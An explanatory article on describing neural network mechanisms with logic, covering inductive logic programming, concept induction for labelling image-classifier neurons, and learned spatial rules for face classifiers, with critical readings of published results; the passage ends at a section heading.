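# Relational and logic-based descriptions of neural network mechanisms

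## Features, circuits and logic programs: the background

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Reading the weights one by one explains very little. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside trained networks and relates them to what the networks do. Most of its results describe features, which are properties such as "this text is in French", each with a number for how strongly it is present. A smaller body of work describes networks with logic. It uses facts about parts and their connections, and rules that hold for any parts in the right arrangement.

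Researchers have long tried to extract logic from neural networks. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for turning what a trained predictor has learned into symbols that both people and computers can interpret. It treats a language as symbolic if its symbols can be combined without limit under grammatical rules and every combination has a meaning. The arrays of numbers inside a network mostly meet neither condition, because their size is fixed and a single entry often means nothing without its neighbours.

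### Neurons, features and circuits

The smallest unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A common choice of σ replaces negative sums with zero. The output y is the neuron's activation for that input. A network's neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to later ones. The state of a layer is the list of its neurons' activations.

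In the simplest case, one neuron represents one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes a neuron whose activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. If changing that activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, the neuron plausibly represents blue. Many neurons, however, respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is that a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

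For this reason the field has largely moved from neurons to features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also affects what the model does about it. Usually the structure is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. A layer's activations h on an input x are then roughly a sum of such directions φ, each with its own strength α:

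h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The survey treats this as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. Where it works, the strengths form a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers or yes/no values describing one object. In machine learning, "feature" is also used more loosely for any column in a data table, so each row is a feature vector too. Both kinds of vector have an entry for each property of the object, but don't record the relations between its parts unless somebody adds an entry for them.

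Features and neurons describe what a network represents at some point in its computation, while circuits describe how the computation proceeds. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's full graph of computations that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes are features or components of the network, and its edges are the flows of information between them. Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the design behind current language models, whose components include attention heads. An attention head moves information from some positions in a text to others, in proportions that it computes from the text. One well-known circuit consists of two attention heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

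A graph of this kind is already relational. Writing `feeds(head1, head2)` for each edge turns the circuit into a list of logical facts, and researchers have recently begun to learn clauses from such lists.

### Two buildings with the same feature vector

A popular way to explain an image classifier is to highlight the regions of the picture that influenced its answer. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, show why relations might matter too. Highlighted windows cannot distinguish a tower, whose windows are above each other, from a bungalow, whose windows are beside each other.

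Feature vectors run into the same trouble. Suppose that the tower has three windows in a stack and the bungalow three in a row. A vector that records the number of windows holds a 3 for both buildings. A set of facts keeps them apart:

```
window(t, w1).    window(t, w2).    window(t, w3).
above(w1, w2).    above(w2, w3).    above(w1, w3).

window(b, v1).    window(b, v2).    window(b, v3).
left_of(v1, v2).  left_of(v2, v3).  left_of(v1, v3).
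```

The words in front of the brackets are predicates. `window(t, w1)` means that w1 is a window of building t, and `above(w1, w2)` that w1 is above w2. One rule, or clause, now picks out the tower:

```
tower(E) :- window(E,A), window(E,B), above(A,B).
```

Capital letters are variables, `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". So E is a tower if it has windows A and B, and A is above B. The part before `:-` is the head of the clause, and the parts after it are its conditions. A logic program is a set of clauses from which further facts follow.

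The variables link the conditions, because whatever object takes the place of A in the first condition must also take it in the third. Since the clause uses variables instead of the names of particular windows, it also applies unchanged to a building with thirty windows.

A propositional description has no variables. It consists of statements that are each true or false, such as "it is raining" and "there is a roof", and combinations of them. It could include "w1 is above w2", but it would need a separate statement for each pair of windows in each building. A relational description uses variables and predicates that take two or more arguments. Rabold and colleagues list other things that logic can express and highlighting leaves out. A metal wheel rim may be acceptable because *all* its blowholes are smaller than half a millimetre, and a person may count as harmless because they are *not*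 holding a weapon.

### How a program learns clauses

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that produces clauses from examples. Stephen Muggleton founded it as a field in 1991. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the usual task by three inputs:

- background knowledge B, the facts and rules that the learner has beforehand, such as the list of windows above;
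- positive examples E⁺, such as `tower(t)`;
- negative examples E⁻, such as `tower(b)`.

The learner must find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. Noisy data often makes this impossible, so most systems look for a hypothesis that, together with B, implies as many positives and as few negatives as possible. Anything that does not follow from the available facts and rules counts as false.

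The task also needs limits on the form of the rules, because without them the number of candidates is infinite. Mode declarations are the most popular kind of limit. For the buildings they might be:

```
modeh(1, tower(+building)).
modeb(*, window(+building, -part)).
modeb(*, above(+part, +part)).
```

The `modeh` line describes the head, and the `modeb` lines describe the permitted conditions. A number limits how often a condition may occur, and an asterisk means there is no limit. A plus sign requires a variable that already occurs in the rule, and a minus sign allows a new one. These lines permit the tower clause but forbid `tower(E) :- above(A,B)`, because nothing in it connects A and B to the building.

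Aleph, which Ashwin Srinivasan developed at Oxford, is one of the most popular ILP systems, and several attempts to describe neural networks in logic rely on it or on the ideas behind it. Its manual, which SWI-Prolog's *aleph* page reproduces, describes a four-step loop that works as follows on the two buildings.

1. Aleph selects a positive example, here `tower(t)`. If none remain, it stops.
2. It builds the most specific clause that implies the example and respects the modes. This "bottom clause" contains everything relevant that the background knowledge implies about t, with variables in place of names: `tower(E) :- window(E,A), window(E,B), window(E,C), above(A,B), above(B,C), above(A,C)`.
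3. It searches for a more general clause with a better score. The search starts from `tower(E)` with no conditions, which makes everything a tower, and adds conditions from the bottom clause, trying shorter clauses before longer ones. By default the score is the number of positive examples covered minus the number of negative ones. With no conditions the score is 1 − 1 = 0, and requiring one window or two leaves it at 0. Adding `above(A,B)` excludes the bungalow and raises it to 1.
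4. It adds the winning clause to its theory, removes the positive examples that the clause covers, and returns to the first step.

The bottom clause keeps the search small because Aleph only has to consider clauses that generalise it. No other clause can cover the chosen example. In this case, Aleph never tries a condition with `left_of`, because the tower has no windows side by side.

A standard demonstration in the Aleph manual has five trains heading east and five heading west. All ten trains have a short car, so that condition alone can't distinguish the two groups. Aleph's final rule is `eastbound(A) :- has_car(A,B), short(B), closed(B)`, which covers all five eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. The variable B matters again because the same car must be both short and closed.

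The result depends on the declarations as well as the data. If the last mode line for the buildings were `above(+part, -part)`, the second part would no longer have to be a known window of the building. The shorter rule `tower(E) :- window(E,A), above(A,B)` would then score just as well, and a search that starts with short clauses would reach it first. Aleph also limits clauses to four literals by default, counting the head, and the tower and train rules both have exactly four. Cropper and Dumančić add that the system's many parameters can greatly affect what it learns, and that even experts find them hard to set. The form of a learned clause about a neural network likewise comes partly from the network and partly from the person who chose the vocabulary and the limits.

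Step 3 depends on a way of telling which of two clauses is more general. ILP systems mostly use a test called theta-subsumption. Take a clause as a set whose members are its head and its conditions, with the conditions marked as such. Clause C₁ subsumes clause C₂ if some substitution θ of terms for variables turns C₁ into a subset of C₂. For example:

```
C1:  tower(E) :- window(E,A).
C2:  tower(X) :- window(X,Y), window(X,Z), above(Y,Z).
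```

Substituting X for E and Y for A turns C₁ into `tower(X) :- window(X,Y)`, whose head and body both appear in C₂. C₁ is therefore at least as general as C₂, meaning that it covers every building C₂ covers and possibly more.

The subsumption test compares only the symbols in clauses, not what follows from them. This restriction is deliberate, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether one clause logically implies another. An algorithm can always decide subsumption, although the work can grow very quickly with the length of the clauses. The test misses some generalisations because, as *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses* notes, subsumption is weaker than implication. For example, suppose a rule says that a block is stable if it rests on a stable block. Applied twice, it implies that a block is stable if it rests on a block that rests on a stable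 block, but no substitution turns the first rule into part of the second. Such gaps arise with recursive rules, in which the same predicate occurs in the head and among the conditions.

### Turning relations into columns

A feature vector can hold the tower rule if we add one column, "has one window above another", with a 1 for the tower and a 0 for the bungalow. Turning relational data into a table in this way is called propositionalisation, and it weakens any simple claim that relations express what feature lists cannot.

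The choice of columns determines which examples can be told apart. *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (Lavrač, Škrlj and Robnik-Šikonja, 2020) discusses trains in which some car is short and some car has a peaked roof. If each property has its own column, a train with one short, peaked car gets the same values as a train with a short flat car and a long peaked one, but a single column for "has a car that is short and peaked" distinguishes them. Any relational pattern of limited size can become a column.

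Any ordinary learning method can use the table, which is a large practical advantage. Lavrač and colleagues combined such tables with learned numerical representations, and their systems could outperform existing relational learners and handle much larger problems. The pioneering system LINUS could not handle conditions that introduce a new object with several possible values, such as "has a window" for a building with three windows. Lavrač and Flach overcame this in *An Extended Transformation Approach to Inductive Logic Programming* by constructing the columns systematically.

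The difficulty is the number of columns. An ILP system extends its candidate clauses step by step, whereas propositionalisation, as *Neural RELAGGS* (2022) describes it, generates all the relational features with certain properties, such as all those up to a maximum size. With four two-argument relations and three variables, there are six ordered pairs of variables, which give 4 × 6 = 24 possible conditions and 2,024 sets of three conditions. Merging the sets that differ only in the names of the variables leaves 340, which a computer can handle easily. With five variables and sets of five conditions, there are about 24 million sets before merging and at least 200,000 afterwards.

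Leaving columns out saves space but loses information. Schouterden, Davis and Blockeel (2019), in *LazyBum*, point out that different relational structures may end up with the same feature vector, and that defining more features reduces the loss. Their system compromises by starting with a small table and adding columns only when a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of tests, can find no good test among the existing ones. On most of their datasets it was about as accurate as three other systems and faster. The two approaches are closer than their names suggest, since a system that builds columns on demand already resembles a clause learner, and Aleph can turn the good clauses it finds into yes/no columns.

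Columns do run out when a pattern has no maximum size. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of addition. A table needs n³ columns to represent the sums of n numbers, and infinitely many for all the natural numbers, while a logic program needs one line. The same holds for paths through a graph:

```
leads_to(X,Y) :- feeds(X,Y).
leads_to(X,Y) :- feeds(X,Z), leads_to(Z,Y).
```

These two clauses cover paths of every length, whereas a description without recursion needs a separate clause for each length. The advantage is smaller for neural networks because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the length of a path through them during one pass. A large enough table could in principle list every path. Aleph also has difficulty learning recursive clauses.

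Interpretability research therefore needs to compare relational rules and feature vectors fairly. If a relational rule outperforms a vector that records only features such as "three windows", the result may only show that the vector was poorly chosen. A stronger test compares the rule with a vector that also has columns for the relations. If the two perform similarly, the case for the rule depends on whether it is shorter, easier to search and read, and applicable to arrangements that nobody thought to list.

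### Agreement and intervention

The examples given to an ILP system determine whether its rules describe buildings or how a network classifies buildings. To describe a network, researchers use the inputs that the network labels "tower" as positive examples, whether or not those inputs show towers. Rabold and colleagues do this for a face classifier and treat the resulting rules as an approximation of the network.

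The natural measure of such an approximation is fidelity, which is how often the description and the network give the same answer. It differs from accuracy, which is how often answers are correct. If the network mistakes a factory chimney for a tower, a description with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake. Ciatto and colleagues make fidelity central to what they call explanation by model simplification, in which a readable model replaces an opaque one.

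A clause can have high fidelity without describing how the network reaches its answers. The tower clause might agree with a network on 970 of 1,000 photographs, a fidelity of 97 per cent, even if the network measures only the building's height. This could happen if nearly all the tall buildings in the collection have stacked windows, because testing for height and testing for stacked windows would then give nearly the same answers. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, can show that information about windows is present, but not that the network uses it.

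In an intervention, the researcher tests the link directly by changing an internal activation or removing a component, then checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. If the clause describes the mechanism, altering whatever represents "above" should make the network classify towers as non-towers and leave unrelated answers unchanged. Barez and colleagues place methods on a scale from correlational to causal evidence, with mechanistic analysis at the causal end because it uses interventions.

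An intervention can miss a mechanism that normally contributes to a behaviour, because other mechanisms may still produce that behaviour when one is removed. A successful intervention shows that a component matters, but not that it is the whole mechanism. An intervention also tests only a specific prediction. If deleting an attention head makes performance collapse, that is evidence that the head matters, but weak evidence for a rule about *why* it matters, since many other rules would predict the same collapse.

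To judge any logical description of a network, then, a reader needs the answers to three questions.

1. **Which objects and predicates does it use?** The objects may be neurons, parts of an image, words or attention heads, and somebody has to decide what counts as a window or as "above". Cropper and Dumančić warn of errors in both directions: a vocabulary that is too small can rule out the right hypothesis, and one with too many irrelevant predicates makes learning worse.
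2. **How do the rules come about?** An ILP system may learn them, another search method may find them, or a person may write them, and in each case the limits on their form shape the result.
3. **How do the researchers test the rules against the network?** They may count agreements, intervene on the internals, or, for some kinds of network, prove that a rule holds for every possible input.

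## Naming single neurons with a large class hierarchy

A single neuron is the smallest part of a network that researchers have tried to describe in logic. A good name for a neuron in an image classifier describes something that is present in the photographs that activate it and absent from those that don't. Many naming methods take the name from a prepared list of words. Concept induction instead searches a formal vocabulary whose classes form a hierarchy, so that every car is also a vehicle.

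### Concept induction

Concept induction resembles ILP, but its results are expressed in description logic. Description logics are formal languages that define classes of objects using other classes and relations between objects. They are commonly used to write ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with rules about how their terms relate.

Two constructions are enough for this section. A ⊓ B is the class of things that are both A and B, and ∃r.A is the class of things that stand in relation r to at least one A. The expression ∃contains.Car therefore describes images that contain a car. As a clause it would be:

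```
e(X) :- contains(X,Y), car(Y).
```

As in ILP, the inputs are positive examples P, negative examples N and background knowledge, here an ontology K. The system looks for a class expression E such that K implies E(p) for every p in P but E(n) for no n in N, or failing that for the best approximations. The neuron studies rank these by coverage, where ⊨ means "implies":

coverage(E) = ( |{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}| ) / |P ∪ N|

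This is the share of all examples that E puts on the correct side.

DL-Learner is one of the most established systems for the task, but Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* that one run can easily take over two hours, and a study of this kind may need thousands of runs. They instead used ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), which is 10 to 100 times faster but searches a narrower range of expressions.

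### A neuron for crosswalks

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, by Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), presents the full procedure for naming neurons. They trained ResNet50V2, a standard image network, to sort photographs into ten types of scene, such as bathroom, highway, skyscraper and street. It reached 86.5 per cent accuracy on validation images. They then examined the 64 neurons in its dense layer, just before the output, because late layers tend to respond to whole objects and early ones to lines and colours.

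The photographs came from ADE20K, a collection whose makers marked the objects in each picture. Dalal and colleagues used only the list of objects in each photograph, not their positions or outlines. They matched each object's name to the class with the same name in a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network never received these labels.

1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and found a maximum activation of 10.90.
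2. Photographs that reached at least 80 per cent of this maximum (8.72) became positive examples, and those at or below 20 per cent (2.18) became negative ones. They left out the rest.
3. ECII returned "cross_walk" as the best label, with a coverage of 0.994.
4. They searched Google Images for the label and ran 186 of the new pictures through the network. The neuron activated for 165 of them, or 88.7 per cent, against 28.9 per cent of the pictures that they had found with other neurons' labels.

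A label was confirmed if at least 80 per cent of the pictures for that label activated the neuron, and "cross_walk" met this threshold. The neuron's mean activation was 4.17 on another 47 crosswalk pictures, set aside for a statistical test, compared with 0.67 on other pictures.

These averages cast doubt on the paper's stated definition of "activated". Dalal and colleagues say that they counted only activations of at least 80 per cent of the maximum, and that 43 of the 47 pictures passed this mark, but then the mean could not be below 7.98. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, lists the first paper's percentages for several other neurons as activations above zero. The figure of 88.7 per cent is therefore almost certainly the share of crosswalk pictures that activated neuron 1 at all.

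Of the 64 neurons, 14 never activated. Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for 20 of the other 50, and 19 of these also passed the statistical test. The exception was "building", whose neuron activated for 81 per cent of the building pictures in the test and 73 per cent of the others. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler apply the method to a second image collection, SUN2012, and find that it transfers.

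### Why high coverage proves little

All 50 labels had coverage above 0.96, including the 30 that failed. The label "plank, casserole" for neuron 58 scored 0.998, higher than "cross_walk", but only 3 of its 80 new pictures (3.75 per cent) activated the neuron, slightly less than the 3.9 per cent of other pictures that did. "Paper_towels, jar" scored 0.999, but none of its 87 pictures activated its neuron.

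One reason is that coverage counts correct answers on both sets, and the negative set is much larger. If 5 photographs activate a neuron strongly and 995 hardly activate it, a label that fits none of the 1,000 photographs is correct on all 995 negatives and scores 0.995. Rare combinations of objects score well because they are absent from nearly every negative photograph. The vocabulary is also so large that some combination is likely to fit a few positive photographs by chance.

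ECII's top-ranked label for a neuron can fail where a lower-ranked one succeeds. For neuron 50, the top-ranked label, "night_table", failed, with 65.6 per cent of its pictures activating the neuron, while the lower-ranked "pillow" succeeded with 99.4 per cent. For neuron 62, the first two labels were both "sideboard", which failed with about 21 per cent, and the third was "buffet", which succeeded with 83.6 per cent.

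The picture search can also introduce errors. In the earlier experiments, Dalal and colleagues noticed that a search for "edifice" returned photographs of a watch with that name. Similarly, a search for "casserole" may return close-ups of food, although the neuron responds to kitchens with a casserole on the stove. When a label fails, the label may be wrong, or the new pictures may be unlike the photographs it came from.

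### Activation by everything else

The rule for confirming a label does not take into account how often the neuron responds to other things. Neuron 43 has the label "central_reservation", the strip that divides the two sides of a large road. It activated for 95.5 per cent of the pictures for that label, but also for 85.0 per cent of the others. The neuron labelled "open_fireplace, coffee_table" was far more selective, activating for 88.5 per cent of the pictures for its label and 16.4 per cent of the others.

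Even neuron 1 activates for 28.9 per cent of photographs without a crosswalk, which is a high rate if its activation is treated as a sign of one. If 20 photographs in a collection of 1,000 showed a crosswalk, the neuron would, at the measured rates, activate for about 18 of them and about 283 of the other 980. Only 6 per cent of its activations would then be correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real crosswalks. In their follow-up, Dalal and colleagues found that 28.2 per cent of non-crosswalk pictures activated neuron 1 at all, 6.8 per cent activated it above a fifth of its maximum, 1.5 per cent above two fifths and 0.5 per cent above three fifths. In the 2023 test, the median activation for crosswalk pictures was 4.13, which is less than two fifths of the neuron's maximum of 10.90, so a two-fifths threshold misses more than half of them.

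The follow-up calls these percentages error margins and checks them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paid workers filled in their missing tags. The 6.8 per cent margin for crosswalks did not hold, because 16.4 per cent of the photographs without a crosswalk passed the same threshold. Across all labels and thresholds, the error was significantly lower than on the Google pictures in 72 of 132 cases. Dalal and colleagues also take a margin of 12.4 per cent for "buffet" to mean that at most about 12.4 per cent of detections are wrong. This does not follow, because the share of wrong detections depends on how rare buffets are as well as on how often other pictures activate the neuron.

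Several neurons together are more selective than one. Neuron 22 alone activated for 99.4 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 54.9 per cent of others. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 were all active for 95.4 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 29.1 per cent of others, and adding neuron 26 lowered the figures to 80.6 and 13.1 per cent. This suggests that the layer spreads the information over several neurons and that no label for a single neuron can describe it fully. A layer of 64 neurons has 2⁶⁴ possible groups, so Dalal and colleagues tried only groups whose members already had related labels.

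### Comparison with other labelling methods

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), the group compared concept induction with two methods that rely on other neural networks, using the same 64 neurons for all three. One, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose each neuron's name from 20,000 common English words. For the other, the group gave the language model GPT-4 the object tags of the positive and negative photographs and asked what set the positive ones apart. The negative tags would not all fit in a prompt, so they included those from only one negative photograph for each type of scene.

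| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels | Mean probe accuracy, linear / non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 91.5% / 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 91.6% / 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 87.6% / 88.9% |

Concept induction ranks first by number of different labels, and GPT-4 by number of neurons. Dalal and colleagues prefer concept induction because repeated labels add little information. GPT-4 repeated labels because it often chose broad names such as "Kitchen", "Bathroom" and "Living Room". These are also among the ten categories that the network learned to output, so they reveal less about what it detects before it produces an answer.

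Dalal and colleagues report that 19 different labels from concept induction and 12 from GPT-4 passed the statistical tests, but their detailed results support 18 and 14. The concept induction count drops because it should not include "building". The GPT-4 count rises because two labels that failed for one neuron passed for others. The third method's count stays at 5. The lead of concept induction is therefore smaller than the published totals suggest.

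For the last column of the table, Dalal and colleagues trained a probe for each candidate label, confirmed or not, to detect the concept from all 64 of the layer's activations. The difference between concept induction and CLIP-Dissect was not significant. They point out that the best 22 of concept induction's 69 concepts averaged about 96 per cent, but this compares its best concepts with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect.

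For neuron 1, the comparison does not distinguish between the names "Cross_walk" and "Street Scene". Both pass with nearly the same figures, since most pictures of crosswalks are also street scenes. GPT-4 proposed "Street Scene", and 92.1 per cent of the pictures for that label activated the neuron, against 29.9 per cent of others. CLIP-Dissect proposed "restaurants", which failed. Choosing between the two passing names would require pictures of streets without crosswalks. Some of the non-crosswalk pictures that activated the neuron came from searches for "central_reservation", "road and car" and "fire_hydrant", which favours the broader name.

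Dalal and colleagues argue that concept induction has the further advantage of transparency, because anyone can trace a label back through the object tags and the hierarchy. This makes it easy to check how a label was chosen, but not how the neuron works, and it doesn't make the labels clearer. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which human judges found GPT-4's labels easier to understand than those from ECII, and labels written by humans best of all.

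### Texture instead of objects

Object names are of little use for earlier layers, or for images without recognisable objects. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026), Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi use measurements of texture instead. They start from a known fault: networks trained on photographs of plants can often classify a 20-by-20-pixel patch better than chance even though it shows little but background. They ask what the hidden neurons respond to in such patches.

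They described each patch by 338 measurements, such as the strength of its edges or its response to Gabor filters, which react to stripes of a certain width and direction. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and stored the results in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that link objects by named relations. In simplified form, the entry for one Gabor measurement looks like this:

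```
image(p).    has_gabor2(p, v).    from_0105_to_0150(v).
```

DL-Learner then searched for expressions such as "an image whose second Gabor value lies between 0.105 and 0.150", with a limit of 60 seconds per run. Dalal and colleagues tested the best expression for each neuron on the 30 per cent of images they had held back. They counted an expression as validated if the images that satisfied it activated the neuron significantly more than the other images did, and the difference was at least medium in size.

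The study covered five image collections, five patch positions, four network designs and three depths, which gave 105,000 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found an expression for 77,027 pairs. Of these, 48,013 could be tested statistically and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4 per cent of the tested pairs and 12.5 per cent of all pairs.

The average validation rate fell from 40.2 per cent at the shallowest of the three depths to 26.9 and then 12.0 per cent. However, the tests differed between depths because a language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which measurements to try at each layer. It chose the two most successful families, edges and Gabor filters, only for the shallowest depth. The Tamura measurements, which capture properties such as coarseness and contrast, allow a fairer comparison because the researchers tried them at every depth. Their rate also fell, from 55.2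 to 46.6 and then 33.6 per cent. Texture thus seems to describe neurons in the middle of these networks better than those near the output.

One might expect networks that rely more on the background to have more neurons with a validated description of background patches. The results do not show this:

| Image collection | Patch accuracy above chance, in percentage points | Validation rate |
|---|---|---|
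| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

Five collections are too few to rule out a connection. The two columns also measure different things, because a network may depend heavily on a background property that none of the 338 measurements captures well. Dalal and colleagues note that their associations do not establish which properties cause the network's decisions, and they leave interventions to future work. The scene studies have the same limitation, because they change the input pictures but never a neuron's activation. A confirmed label therefore describes when a neuron is active but does not show how the network uses that activation.

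### What "has a part that is a wheel" would add

The scene studies use a lot of structured knowledge, but their labels are not relational descriptions. The hierarchy consists of rules with a single variable, such as "X is a vehicle if X is a car". The only relation is between an image and the objects in it, so every label is a class or a combination of classes. A table with one yes/no column per class would hold the same information. The top-ranked labels do not include broad classes such as "vehicle" or "furniture".

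The raw output can look more relational than it is. One expression that Dalal and colleagues print is, in essence, ∃imageContains.(Table ⊓ Bed). Literally, it describes an image containing a single object that is both a table and a bed. They interpret it as the presence of a table and a bed, which should be written ∃imageContains.Table ⊓ ∃imageContains.Bed. The plant study has a similar limitation. Its graph contains hundreds of relations, but each one links a patch to exactly one value, so it holds the same information as a column in a data table.

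A condition on parts would go further. Suppose that a neuron responds to cars, bicycles and office chairs on castors, but not to boats or ordinary chairs. "Vehicle" is wrong for it in both directions, and no combination of classes fits unless the hierarchy happens to have a class of wheeled things. With a relation for parts, the description is short:

```
n(E) :- contains(E,X), has_part(X,Y), wheel(Y).
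```

In description logic this is ∃contains.∃hasPart.Wheel. One can also add a condition on X, such as being a chair. The description "a chair with a wheel" then excludes a room where a wheel leans against an ordinary chair. A table would need a column for the whole pattern, as it did for the short, peaked railway cars.

ADE20K already contains the facts needed for such descriptions, since it records nearly 200,000 parts of objects. Dalal and colleagues say they left the richer annotations out of the 2024 comparison for simplicity and speed. DL-Learner could use these annotations, but it cannot handle a hierarchy of 2 million classes.

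Ordinary class expressions still could not represent the clause for the tower, which requires two windows of the same building, one above the other. The nearest equivalent, ∃hasWindow.∃above.Window, describes a building with a window that is above some window, possibly one in another building. Because the expression has no variable for referring back to the first building, it cannot require both windows to belong to it.

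## Rules about the arrangement of parts in image classifiers

Clauses can describe how the parts of a single picture are arranged. Rabold and colleagues learned such clauses for three image classifiers. The clauses describe a network's final output rather than one neuron's activation, but the facts in them come from the network's inner layers.

### Normal and scrambled faces

The three networks had to distinguish normal faces from scrambled ones. Rabold and colleagues made both kinds of picture from FASSEG, a collection of portraits with the eyes, nose and mouth marked. They covered the features of each portrait with a skin-like texture and pasted on eyes, noses and mouths from a set of FASSEG portraits, either in the normal arrangement or mixed up. Because both kinds of picture contain pasted features, the networks should not be able to tell them apart by traces of the pasting.

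A list of parts can't be used to tell the two kinds of picture apart, because every picture has two eyes, one nose and one mouth, and therefore the same feature vector, (2, 1, 1). A classifier that receives only this vector must give the same answer for every picture, so it is right half the time if the two kinds are equally common.

Rabold and colleagues further trained three standard networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, on 18,002 of the collages. All three had already been trained on ordinary photographs. After the further training, each exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on 1,998 test pictures, half normal and half scrambled.

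### From activations to a rule

Aleph needs facts, while the layers of a network contain only numbers. Rabold and colleagues got from one to the other in four steps:

1. They trained linear detectors for eyes, noses and mouths on the activations of each network. At each place in the picture, a detector computes a weighted sum of the nearby activations to decide whether the part is there. They used 452 marked pictures for training and validation and 48 for testing, and averaged 15 training runs.
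2. They turned detections into positions by taking the centre of the largest detected patch for the nose and the mouth, and the centres of the two largest patches for the eyes.
3. They turned positions into relations. Part A is `top_of` part B if it is higher and the sideways distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. The definition of `left_of` is analogous, so an eye can be both above the nose and to the left of it.
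4. They gave Aleph the facts about 100 test pictures, 50 that the network classified as faces and 50 that it did not. For each group they chose the pictures on which the network was least certain.

For a normal face, the facts include these:

```
contains(f1, n).   isa(n, nose).    top_of(n, m).
contains(f1, m).   isa(m, mouth).   top_of(e1, n).
contains(f1, e1).  isa(e1, eye).    top_of(e2, n).
contains(f1, e2).  isa(e2, eye).    left_of(e1, e2).
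```

The detectors were rough. Their intersection over union (the area shared by the detected and marked regions, divided by the total area the two cover) would be 1 for a perfect match. It was above 0.22 for every part in every network, and 0.35 for eyes in VGG16. The method tolerates such errors because it uses only the centres of the patches.

From the VGG16 examples, Aleph learned a single rule:

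```
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose),
           contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth), top_of(A,B),
           contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).
```

In words, a picture is a face if it contains a nose and a mouth, the nose is above the mouth, and some part C is above the nose. The rule does not specify what C is, but C can only be an eye, because the picture has one nose and one mouth and the mouth is below the nose.

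Aleph found the same rule for ResNeXt-50 and a different one for AlexNet. Rabold and colleagues then compared each rule with its network on all 1,998 test pictures, apparently including the 100 that Aleph had learned from. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Network | Fidelity of its rule | Pictures on which rule and network differ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 |
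| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 |

### Two spatial conditions determine the face

Scrambling a face seems to rearrange its four parts among four fixed places (two at the top, one in the middle and one at the bottom), which is probably why the rule is so short. Rabold and colleagues describe the positions of the parts as permuted, and write that they pasted the new features where the original ones had been. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods for finding concepts in networks, gives the example of an eye and a nose that have swapped places.

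The data do not distinguish left eyes from right eyes, so the positions of the nose and mouth determine the arrangement, giving 4 × 3 = 12 possibilities. Only one is a normal face. The nose is above the mouth in five arrangements: the normal face and the four with the nose at the top and the mouth in the middle or at the bottom. Some part is above the nose in the six arrangements with the nose in the middle or at the bottom. Only the normal face meets both conditions.

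The two conditions thus determine the whole face, so the rule defines the task correctly. It would be wrong for more varied pictures, because a face with the nose above the mouth, one eye above the nose and the other eye on the chin also satisfies the rule. Such a face cannot occur if the parts only swap places.

AlexNet's rule reaches nearly the same result in another way. It requires a nose, a mouth and a third part that is above both of them and to the left of the nose. The two "above" conditions alone would also accept a face whose nose and mouth are swapped. The `left_of` condition presumably excludes most of these faces, because an eye is usually more than twice as far above the mouth's normal position as it is to the side of it, so it would not count as left of a nose placed there.

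Separating the two kinds of face requires relations, but variables add little. Three types of part and two relations give only 14 possible yes/no columns, such as "the nose is above the mouth" and "an eye is to the left of the nose". A decision tree could find the VGG16 rule using two of these columns. Variables would matter more in pictures with an unknown number of parts, such as group photographs. Rabold and colleagues' method assumes exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, which they name as a limitation.

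### Fidelity to a network that is nearly always right

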